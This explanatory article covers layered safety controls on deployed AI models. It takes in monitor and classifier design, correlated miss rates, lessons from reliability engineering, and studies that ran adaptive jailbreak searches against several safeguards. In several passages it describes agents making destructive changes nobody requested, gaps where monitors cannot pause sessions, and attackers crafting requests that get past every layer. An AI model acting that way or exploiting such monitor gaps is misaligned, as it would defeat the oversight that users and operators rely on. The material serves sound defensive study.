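# Adding, Replacing and Retiring Safety Controls in Deployed AI Systems

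## What a safeguard stack is, and what adding or replacing a layer means

Companies that offer large AI models to the public use several safety controls. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they use other software to check what users send, what the model writes and how each account behaves over time. Each control is a layer. A deployed system's safeguard stack consists of all its layers, the order in which they run and the rule that combines their results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's Gemini models, describes separate checks on inputs and outputs as standard for frontier models, the most capable ones in use.

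Safeguard stacks change often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks with every launch since February 2026. Readers of such an announcement learn what was added, but they may not learn whether the existing controls run as before, run but do less, or have been removed. This matters because a system that gains one layer and loses another can end up weaker than it was.

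### One request, from prompt to account review

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model in September, describes a current stack in some detail. Suppose a user asks Astra, through a coding tool, to look for flaws in server software and write a program that exploits them. The user might be a security tester working for the server's owner, or an intruder.

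The request first goes to a classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or not, or sorts it by subject. Astra's first classifier is fast and checks only whether the message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. It passes a question about baking but flags the exploit request, which then gets a slower, more careful check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens somewhat differently. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each detecting one type of harm. If one of them detects a probable attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that Claude reads before the user's message. Anthropic stops Claude from responding altogether only in a narrow set of cases. It also compares the hashes of uploaded images, a sort of digital fingerprint,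 with a database of known child abuse material.

The model then reads the conversation and may decline. This trained refusal cannot be switched off, since it is part of the model's weights, the numbers set by training. But OpenAI also trained Astra on a stricter boundary, which it turns on for accounts it considers higher risk. Under that boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests (those useful for both defence and attack) that it would ordinarily accept.

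While Astra writes, a probe reads its activations, the internal values the model computes to produce each word. OpenAI calls its probes activation classifiers. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the probes again for each model, and it uses them only for higher-risk cases. The Gemini paper presents probes as a promising alternative to monitors that read text, which add more delay and computation. Astra uses both together instead of replacing one with the other.

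The output check comes next. A language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner reads the response, classifies it using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. OpenAI sets this layer stricter than Astra's own refusals. For example, it restricts the development of chained exploits for anyone outside the company's programme for vetted users. Our user may therefore not receive an answer even if Astra did not refuse the request.

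When Astra works as an agent, running commands as well as writing text, an additional monitor checks for misalignment. Misalignment here means that the agent acts outside the user's intentions, for example by making destructive changes that nobody requested. A monitor is any system that watches outputs, reasoning or actions and flags, escalates or stops them. This one reads the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation, and it can pause or end the session. It does not hold each step for approval, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

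The slowest layer deals with accounts. If a user repeatedly tries to chain exploits, OpenAI may send the account to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then add monitoring, restrict what the account can do, or ban it. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation for the same purpose. Software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose a campaign whose individual messages look harmless.

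The same model can have a different stack in each product, and few requests pass through all of these layers. OpenAI does not apply the misalignment monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for software developers, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time in that interface. On some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause anything, because nothing links one request to the next.

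### How verdicts combine

Under the simplest rule, any layer can block a request. If a developer adds a layer without changing the others, the stack's miss rate (the share of harmful cases that get through) can only fall or stay the same, and its false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests it blocks) can only rise or stay the same.

In a cascade, a layer that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more accurate layer that uses more. Astra's topic classifier and safety reasoner work this way. The second layer can clear many harmless requests that the first one flagged, but harmful requests that the first one missed never reach it. OpenAI runs more than one topic classifier and escalates a request if any of them flags it, which should reduce the number of misses. Because the second layer depends on the first for its input, a developer who retires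 the first must either send all traffic to the second or find another way to select cases for it.

A gate, by contrast, opens only after several approvals. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders fuller use of Astra's cybersecurity skills. An individual has to verify their identity, request access and switch on an extra level of account security. Anyone who skips the last step keeps standard access. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the Daybreak Blue access level.

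A classifier typically reaches its verdict by producing a score and flagging anything that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more harm but also refuses more innocent people. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of classifiers that look for malicious instructions aimed at a model, points out that a threshold gives the intended balance only if the scores match how often flagged events occur. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and developers can correct much of this by rescaling the scores after training. The same threshold of 0.9 may therefore be strict on one version of a classifier and lax on the next.

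### Accumulation, replacement and displacement

Accumulation means adding a new layer while the older ones keep working as before. OpenAI introduced its activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra. It carried them over to Astra and added the misalignment monitor for outside users. By the company's description, this is accumulation, but confirming that the older layers kept their full strength would require comparing the thresholds before and after the change.

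Replacing a layer means adding a new one that does the same job and switching the old one off. For example, a chat service might block messages that contain any word on a list. Its engineers then train a classifier, find that it catches what the list caught, and delete the list.

Displacement is harder to spot. The older layer stays in place, but the developer relaxes it, routes traffic around it or stops maintaining it because a newer layer seems sufficient. If those engineers had kept the word list but stopped adding new slang to it, the list would still appear in every diagram of the system while catching a little less each month. Daybreak comes close to displacement, though openly and for a limited group. OpenAI loosens some content blocks for vetted users and relies more on identity checks and accountability, but keeps the monitoring and the blocks on the most dangerous help.

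Updating a control is different from adding a new kind of control, and Astra's topic screening involves both. OpenAI updated the topic classifiers it had used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models, and it runs them alongside classifiers that read activations. The update replaces one model with a better one that does the same job on the same evidence. The new version can still miss things that the old one caught, which is why developers run regression tests. OpenAI retried known attacks on Astra's safeguards and reported no material regressions. The activation classifiers use different evidence, so they may catch things that a text classifier misses, though they may also miss things that it would catch. If both changes are described only as "improved classifiers", readers can't tell whether the number of independent checks increased.

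Removing a layer also differs from quietly weakening it. When a developer removes a layer, engineers know the date, and the next system card may omit its heading. A developer can weaken a layer without any such event by raising its threshold, exempting some customers, or having it only log violations it used to block. Some of these changes are reasonable. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and said it would keep calibrating them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. That could mean a more accurate classifier or a more permissive one, so the announcement is not evidence that displacement has taken place.

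### Defence in depth

The reasoning behind safeguard stacks is older than AI. "Defence in depth" began as a military term for holding several lines rather than one. Nuclear engineers adopted it for reactors, where the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building all stand between radioactive material and the outside world. The psychologist James Reason later gave the idea its best-known image, a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

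The same picture now appears in official writing on AI. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces a Swiss cheese diagram in its coverage of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that defence in depth "may be needed" to prevent certain harmful outcomes, because individual safeguards have limits. Their example is a model with safety training, input filters, output filters and content monitors. The endorsement is cautious, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Three months earlier, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated more firmly that combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring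 strengthens overall protection against misuse.

Those statements support having several layers, but they do not settle whether a particular old layer is still worth keeping once a new one arrives. That depends largely on which cases each layer misses. If layers miss the same cases more often than expected by chance, their failures are correlated, and an extra layer adds less protection than it appears to. OpenAI gives this as its reason for training Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

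Developers also don't treat all layers as equally important. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment, the model's own disposition to behave as intended, as the main protection against misaligned behaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes that the monitors cannot replace good alignment and that it wants future models never to trigger them. If that happens, someone will have to decide whether to keep running a monitor that never raises an alert, which could mean either that the model is behaving perfectly or that the monitor has stopped working.

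### What outsiders can see

Bengio and colleagues note that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring. Some of this secrecy is justified, because details such as exact thresholds could help attackers. OpenAI left out details that carry this risk from the safeguards chapter of the Astra card, which is a public summary of an internal report.

Comparing the safeguards on two models does not reliably show whether a developer has retired one. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. An observer who found a Mythos 5 safeguard missing from Sonnet 5 might conclude that Anthropic had retired it, when the company had matched the stack to the model's abilities.

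The public record is not enough to establish whether developers announce new safeguards more readily than removals, because it includes only the removals and relaxations they chose to mention and offers no way to estimate the rest. Developers have an obvious motive to publicize additions more than removals, but the claim that they do is a guess, and at least one case counts against it. Anthropic stated openly that Claude Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that it permits searching source code for vulnerabilities at all access levels. The company presented this change as support for defensive work and did not credit a newer layer with making it safe, so it is a loosening but not displacement as defined above.

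## The arithmetic of keeping or retiring a layer

Suppose a chat service runs an old filter that misses 10% of harmful requests, and its engineers have just trained a classifier that misses 5%. They can run both and block a request if either one flags it, or they can switch the filter off. To decide, they need to know how often the filter catches harmful requests that the classifier misses, which they can't work out from the two miss rates alone.

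### The joint miss rate

For each harmful request, let M₁ equal 1 if the filter misses it and 0 if the filter catches it, and let M₂ do the same for the classifier. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful requests that get past both. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

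joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + covariance of M₁ and M₂

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation, ρ. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), which gives:

joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

This formula is exact for any two layers that judge the same inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies it to defences around language models and points out that the usual argument for stacking defences, that their miss rates multiply, assumes ρ = 0.

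The hopeful case is ρ = 0, where a miss by the classifier gives no information about whether the filter will miss too, and the pair lets through 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. A negative correlation would be better still, but it can only be slight here because the joint miss rate can't fall below zero. A positive correlation can be much larger. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives a formula for the highest correlation that two miss rates allow, which is about 0.69 for 10% and 5%. At that correlation, the filter misses everything that the classifier misses.

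| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Leak with both layers | Extra leak if the filter goes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 (lowest possible) | 0% | 5.0 points |
| 0 | 0.5% | 4.5 points |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 3.2 points |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 1.9 points |
| 0.6 | 4.4% | 0.6 points |
| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5.0% | 0 points |

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the classifier alone lets 500 through. If ρ = 0.4, which is close to the median that Yang measured between pairs of AI judges, the two layers together let about 311 through. The filter therefore catches 189 of the classifier's 500 misses, or 38%, although it catches 90% of harmful requests overall. Switching it off would still increase the number of harmful requests that get through by about 60%. As Alotaibi and Ahmed put it, correlation reduces the gain from a second layer but doesn't eliminate it, as long as that layer blocks some requests that the first lets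 through.

The engineers need the 38% figure, and they have to run the filter on the classifier's misses to get it, because testing each layer alone won't produce it. Improving a layer's own score may not help the stack at all. Yang describes a pack of extra rules that cut a rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three AI judges had let through.

We can use the same figure to estimate the effect of displacement. If the engineers keep the filter but stop updating it, and it then catches only half as many of the classifier's misses, the leak rate rises from 3.1% to about 4%.

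### The price in false refusals

The extra layer also raises the false refusal rate, because any one layer can refuse a harmless request. If the filter and the classifier each wrongly refuse 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they refuse 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Ten such layers would refuse nearly 10%.

Correlation has the opposite effect on false refusals, because two layers that wrongly refuse the same people turn away fewer people in total than two that refuse different people. With a correlation of 0.4 between the false refusals, the pair would refuse about 1.6% of harmless requests.

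The trade-off depends on how common harmful requests are. If the service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, keeping the filter stops about 19 more harmful requests and refuses about 9,900 more harmless ones. That is roughly 500 harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped. A developer might accept this if the harm is help with a biological weapon, and would probably reject it if the harm is spam. If one request in 100 were harmful, the ratio would be about 50 to one.

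Comparing a 3.1% leak with a 5% leak also overstates the filter's benefit, because the filter and classifier together refuse twice as many harmless requests as the classifier alone. Engineers who retire the filter could lower the classifier's threshold until it also refuses 2% of harmless requests. If the classifier then misses fewer than 3.1% of harmful requests, it outperforms the pair at the same refusal rate, and there must be another reason to keep the filter. One possible reason is backup, since a service with only one layer has no other layer to rely on if that one fails.

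All of this assumes that either layer can block a request on its own. In a cascade, the filter instead sends only the requests it flags to the classifier. A harmful request then gets through if either layer clears it, so the cascade misses 10% + 5% − 3.1%, or about 11.9%. A harmless request is refused only if both layers flag it, so false refusals almost disappear. Retiring the filter and sending all traffic to the classifier would cut the miss rate to 5%, but it would use more computation and cause more false refusals. With the same two models and the same correlation, retiring the filter can therefore raise or lower the miss rate, depending on how the developer has connected them.

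### Cases that are hard for everyone

Engineers in other fields encountered correlated failure long before language models had classifiers. Copying a program protects against a broken computer but not against a bug, since every copy has the same bug. Some safety-critical projects therefore use design diversity, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job in the hope that their mistakes will differ. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the results. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777, partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch errors in the requirements.

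The best-known test is an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Many people in the United States nevertheless took the shared failures as a reason to avoid design diversity.

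Why would teams that never spoke to each other make programs that fail together? The explanation that Littlewood and colleagues set out comes from a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two teams that work entirely separately will both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

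probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be about 0.003%, but the model gives 0.37%, roughly 110 times as much.

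Shared difficulty alone could produce the numbers in the filter example. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 harmful requests are hard, perhaps because they use a rare language or because the harm depends on context outside the conversation. The filter misses nine in ten of these and the classifier misses two in three. The layers fail independently within the hard group, so 300 requests get past both. Among the 9,500 easier requests, the filter misses 550 and the classifier misses 167, again independently, so about 10 get past both. The total is 310, almost exactly what ρ = 0.4 gives, although neither layer influences the other.

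The breakdown also shows that the old filter catches about 190 requests that the classifier misses, about 157 of which are easy. If the next version of the classifier stops missing easy requests, the filter will lose most of its benefit, and about as many hard requests will get through as before.

Different inputs may be hard for layers built by different methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the model by giving each method its own difficulty function, which replaces the variance with a covariance that can be negative. In principle, two layers can therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this for a real system without measuring it. They also warn that the two best individual methods may not make the best pair, because two weaker methods with more different blind spots can do better together. But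 a very different second method can be so unreliable that using the better method twice would have been safer. And under a majority vote among three programs, a mixture of methods can be worse than a single method.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Parts can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. In a lecture at the Politecnico di Milano, Zio (2025) calculates how many components, each with a 0.2 probability of failure, must run in parallel to bring the chance of total failure below one in ten billion. Fifteen are enough if they fail independently. But if all 15 share a power supply that fails with probability one in 100,000, the chance of total failure is at least one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times the target.

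The example also applies to retiring layers. With only nine of those components, the chance that all of them fail together is already about a twentieth of the chance that the power supply fails. An engineer could remove the other six and hardly change the system's reliability. Those six would become useful again only if someone made the power supply more reliable.

Reliability engineers often summarise shared causes of failure in one number, the beta factor. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines it as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. Engineers using IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, estimate it from a checklist of about 40 questions about factors such as physical separation, differences in technology and staff training. The result is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that make decisions, and between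 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on those decisions.

Those percentages are small, but shared causes can still account for most joint failures, especially when the individual components are reliable. If two components each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. With a beta factor of 10%, a shared cause disables both once in 10,000 demands, which is a hundred times as often.

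Rausand notes some flaws in the model. It assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once, so it can't represent a cause that disables three out of five. It also holds the total failure rate fixed, so reducing shared failures appears in the model to increase independent ones.

The standard's ranges don't carry over to AI safeguards. They describe equipment that breaks down, whereas a classifier mostly fails by misjudging particular inputs while running normally. Rausand's list of things that can make components fail together transfers more easily. It includes having the same design, software, procedures and maintenance staff. For a safeguard stack, the equivalents would probably include a shared base model and training data, one written policy that defines what counts as harmful, and one team that updates everything. If the policy leaves out a type of harm, every layer trained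 on it may miss that type.

### Choosing layers for their differences

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, extend these results to deliberate attacks, with intrusion detectors as their main example. They argue that probability still applies because the defender doesn't know what will arrive next, even though the attacker knows what he is doing. Each extra detector adds false alarms, upkeep and running time, so a defender has to choose which ones to use.

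They distinguish three ways to make redundant parts differ. Separation keeps the parts away from common influences, for example by running them on different machines. Forced diversity requires the people who build the parts to use different methods. Tailored diversity makes each layer strong against the threats most likely to get past the others, which they think defence in depth requires.

Tailoring depends on measuring each layer by type of attack. Suppose the harmful requests in the earlier example of the filter and the classifier come in two equally common types. The filter misses 2% of the first type and 18% of the second, and the classifier misses 9% of the first and 1% of the second, so their overall miss rates are still 10% and 5%. Together, the layers can't miss more of a type than the better one misses alone, so they let through at most 2% of the first type and 1% of the second,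 or 1.5% overall, whether or not they fail independently. If they do fail independently within each type, they let through only 0.18%, less than the 0.5% found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

The filter is far more valuable here than it was at ρ = 0.4, though its overall miss rate is the same. Littlewood and Strigini complain that published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only averages, which hide this kind of difference. They add that attackers control the mix of attacks. In this example, if attackers used only the first type, at most 2% of their requests would get past the filter and classifier together, compared with 9% past the classifier alone.

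### Order and adversaries

The formula applies only when both layers check the same input at the same time. Real stacks often run layers in sequence, and Alotaibi and Ahmed note that an earlier layer can change the input to a later one, for example by adding a warning to the prompt or scrambling some of its characters. The later layer's miss rate, measured on ordinary prompts, may not hold for the altered ones. Retiring the earlier layer changes the input again, so the 5% rate that the engineers measured with the filter running might not hold without it.

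An adaptive attacker is a bigger problem because the joint miss rate is an average over some collection of harmful requests, and attackers don't have to send a representative sample. In the shared-difficulty example above, someone who learned to produce only hard requests would get 60% of them past both layers, even though only 3.1% of harmful requests get through on average.

Testing each layer against its own attacker doesn't show how often an attacker would get past the whole stack. If testers extract the same forbidden instructions past the filter and, separately, past the classifier, they may have used a different prompt each time, and the classifier might have stopped the prompt that beat the filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish the harmful tasks that are reachable past each layer, the prompts that defeat both layers at once, and the success of an attacker who works against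 the assembled stack. The first two don't determine the third. A prompt that gets past every layer may be much harder to find than the separate results suggest, but an attacker who can keep trying against the whole stack may find one anyway. In their own tests, combining the separately measured miss rates underestimated the leak rate in every comparison precise enough to tell. Deciding whether to retire a layer therefore requires attacking the stack twice, once with the old layer and once without it, and letting the attacker adapt each time.

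## Why safety controls pile up in other industries

Engineers can calculate what an old safety control is worth, but organisations often keep or drop controls without doing so. Construction firms, nuclear operators and space agencies have been adding controls for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have studied what happened to the older ones. Some researchers worry that useless controls accumulate because nobody ever removes anything. Others worry that people take less care when they know there is a backup.

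### Safety clutter

In 2018, Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that are kept up in the name of safety but do nothing to make the actual work safer. *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of construction sites by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises the three mechanisms that Rae's group proposed for how clutter arises. Duplication means running several activities that serve the same function. Generalisation means applying a rule outside the setting that needs it, such as making office staff follow protocols meant for high-risk field work. Over-specification means writing out a simple practice in so much detail that it becomes a burden.

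Rae's group also described two asymmetries. Adding a safety task is easier than removing one. Accidents and outside pressure repeatedly prompt organisations to add tasks, but organisations rarely have occasion to review old ones and drop some. The number of tasks can therefore keep growing even if each addition made sense at the time.

The 2018 paper explains how clutter builds up but doesn't measure how much there is. Raheemy and colleagues describe it as theoretical. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) groups it with studies that consulted frontline workers or stayed within single organisations, which may miss what clients and regulators contribute to clutter.

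Lim's team, at RMIT University in Melbourne, therefore interviewed 18 people from the Australian construction industry for 60 to 90 minutes each. Nine worked for contractors, three for trade unions, two for clients, two for safety regulators, one for an employers' association and one for a consultancy. They used the word "clutter" for practices that exist mainly to demonstrate compliance, useful practices taken too far, and practices that no longer fit the work.

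One of their examples is the safe work method statement, which lists the hazards of a high-risk job and how to control them. The consultant said that each statement starts small and gains text after every incident or near miss. Nobody takes anything out, so it may run to 50 pages after a few years. "By trying to cover everything, we cover nothing," the consultant said. The employers' representative said that firms know nobody reads these statements, so they also hand out "Take 5" cards, short checklists that workers complete just before a task. According to one contractor, workers now mostly fill in the cards to get the paperwork done. This resembles displacement, except that the older control had already stopped working when the newer one arrived.

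In another case, a firm installed trackers that showed where its vehicles were in real time, but it still required the old journey form. The trackers could have replaced the form completely if the firm had decided to retire it.

A regulator told Lim's team that firms keep old policies because they fear being held responsible if they change one and an incident follows. A union representative described procedures as a shield for employers, who can say after an accident that the worker didn't follow them. Firms also can't always cut paperwork on their own. One contractor counted nine audits in 20 days, and another dealt with four or five external auditors a year who disagreed about what its system should contain. Keeping a useless form may well be the sensible choice for the manager who has to decide, because the form takes only a little of each worker's time and the manager could be blamed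 personally for removing it.

Clutter can also cause harm. One contractor repeated its rules for working at height across so many documents that a single change in the law required about 20 updates. If the firm missed one or two, its workers had conflicting instructions.

These findings all rest on the opinions of a small group. More than half of its members spoke for contractors or employers, and large construction firms helped fund the research. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested what happens when firms remove the supposed clutter. Raheemy and colleagues, who ran three focus groups and visited 11 building sites, found that much clutter consists of useful activities done badly. They call this conditional clutter, and it needs redesigning. Only pure clutter has little value however well people do it. An organisation that mistakes conditional clutter for pure clutter may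 remove useful protections.

### Solutions that people don't think of

Fear of blame can only stop people from removing a control if they have considered removing it. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments which suggest that people often don't consider removing things.

In one experiment, participants had to stabilize a flat Lego roof that stood over a Lego figure and rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar. They earned a dollar, minus 10 cents for every block they added. The best solution was to remove the single block so that the roof lay directly on the pillar. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that 40 of the 98 people who heard only about the charge for adding did this. The researchers told another 99 people that removing pieces was free, and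 60 of them removed the block. The share rose from 41% to 61%, though with groups of this size the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 33 percentage points.

Adams explains in University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* that people in both groups already knew removal was free when the researchers quizzed them. The reminder therefore seems to have worked by bringing the option to mind. In the other experiments, people were also more likely to miss good removals when they had only one chance to notice that adding worked badly, or when they had more demands on their attention. Someone patching a safety system in the days after an accident probably works under similar conditions.

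The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Meyvis and Yoon (2021), in *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving*, mention a university president who asked for ideas for improvement. Only 11% of the suggestions involved removing a rule, practice or programme. But Meyvis and Yoon doubt that the bias towards adding always applies, because when people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they more often undo something they did than add something they failed to do.

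The main finding has held up so far, though there is little evidence. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt, which succeeded. Fillon and colleagues collected 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for taking something away, so about a fifth were subtractive. In *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) repeated the Lego task and found these differences. The cause is less certain. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, which compares people with two language models, lists several possible causes, including that people get more recognition for adding things.

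People may keep an unnecessary control because they never thought to remove it or because they are afraid to, and these problems need different remedies. A yearly review of which controls could be removed would help a team that had never considered the question, but would do little for a manager who already knows the journey form is useless and worries about signing the order to scrap it.

### Relying on the other barrier

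Clutter mostly wastes effort, but Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra protection can also make a system less safe. He wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when American nuclear sites were rushing to add guards, and described three ways this can backfire.

The first is common-mode error, in which one fault disables every component. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his illustration, in which 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 and the aircraft can fly on any one engine, a single-engine aircraft crashes once in 1,000 flights. A second engine lowers the rate to about 0.8 crashes per 1,000 flights, but a third raises it to 1.2, which is worse than with one engine. Boeing used this kind of analysis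 when it chose two engines for the 777.

Yellman's *Redundancy in Designs* (2006) distinguishes failures that one part causes in another from failures with a shared external cause, such as the power supply discussed earlier. Adding parts creates more places for the first kind of failure to start, but not the second.

The second mechanism is social shirking. Unlike spare engines, guards and inspectors know that colleagues are checking too, and may check less carefully as a result. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, and none of them noticed that its switches were apparently upside down. This explanation is a guess, since a hard-to-see error could also get past 100 careful reviewers.

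The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks. Sagan's main case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in, with the second as a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather might make the first ring slow to seal. Four senior Thiokol managers initially supported a delay but, according to Sagan, changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the joint failed. The managers had treated the two failures as independent, as described in the previous section, but the same cold caused both.

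Others explain the Challenger decision differently. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's procedures had gradually made a known risk seem normal. Sagan replies that Vaughan doesn't explain why people followed those procedures that night. These accounts are compatible, and one accident can't show how often a backup makes people careless.

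Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made a broader objection. Sagan had shown that planners need to think carefully about extra guards, but he had not shown that extra guards do harm. In Sagan's shirking model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn kept the starting point but had each new guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If the guards succeed or fail independently, the three assumptions give these results for the whole force:

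| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Whether a sixth guard badly weakens the force or hardly matters depends on a number that nobody had measured publicly. Bunn adds that a larger force might make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from attackers who outgunned them, but with more colleagues they might stay and fight. He proposed collecting data from mock attacks, although guards know when they are being tested and are less likely to shirk then. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism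 is possible, but it can't provide the missing measurement either.

### How far the comparison goes

This research applies to AI safeguards only by analogy. The studies cover building sites, guards, Lego and one space shuttle, and none looked at how a company decides what to do with an old classifier.

The findings about people probably carry over best to AI safeguards, because people run them. An engineer may spend less time tuning a classifier when a second one is running, even though the second doesn't directly affect the first. A reviewer may dismiss an alert because another check comes later. Executives might also release a more capable model sooner because a new monitor is in place, as the Thiokol managers accepted a colder launch because of the second O-ring. Blame could work as it does in construction, since an engineer who retires a filter a month before a serious incident will have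 to explain why.

Some parts of a stack also resemble paperwork. A system prompt or written content policy is easy to lengthen after each incident, and an extra sentence adds little to running costs. Developers looking for clutter could reasonably start with the sentences there that nobody can now connect to a problem.

The operator of an automated filter can measure the computing power it uses and the delay it adds, whereas few construction firms know what a journey form costs them. The filter also records what it blocks, and engineers can test the stack without it before deciding to remove it. Removal should therefore be easier than on a building site, and might be too easy. An operator sees the filter's cost every month but sees its benefit only in tests of the whole stack. A company that watches its computing bill more closely than its miss rate could have the opposite problem from the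 construction firms and retire layers that are still useful.

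## Experiments on whether layers fail together or interfere

Two studies from 2026 put several AI safeguards through the same tests and recorded which cases each one missed. One set an adaptive attacker against safeguards for a chat model, and the other used a fixed set of actions that an AI agent might propose, some of them dangerous. Older work on image classifiers instead covers cases where one defence makes another less effective or exposes the model to a new risk.

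### Seven safeguards around a small model

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, tested Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that gives harmful answers fairly easily, with seven safeguards. They repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and age that refuses far more readily. Two safeguards are filters that look for statistically odd wording in the prompt. Two are probes, one near the start of the network and one halfway through. A guard model, a separate language model, classifies prompts and answers as harmful or harmless. Another safeguard adds a reminder to refuse harmful requests. The last, an aggregator, sends the model several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer of the kind that most copies produced.

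The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each request and each safeguard, they ran an automated search for a prompt that would get past the safeguard and produce a harmful answer. Another language model graded the answers. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times with different random seeds.

Alotaibi and Ahmed later revised the study as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the paper mentioned earlier for its correlation formula. The original version reported correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 pairs it could measure. These were weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they appeared, because the searches against different safeguards used the same random numbers. Two safeguards that blocked nothing would therefore face identical prompts and fail on the same requests. The revision gives each search its own random numbers.

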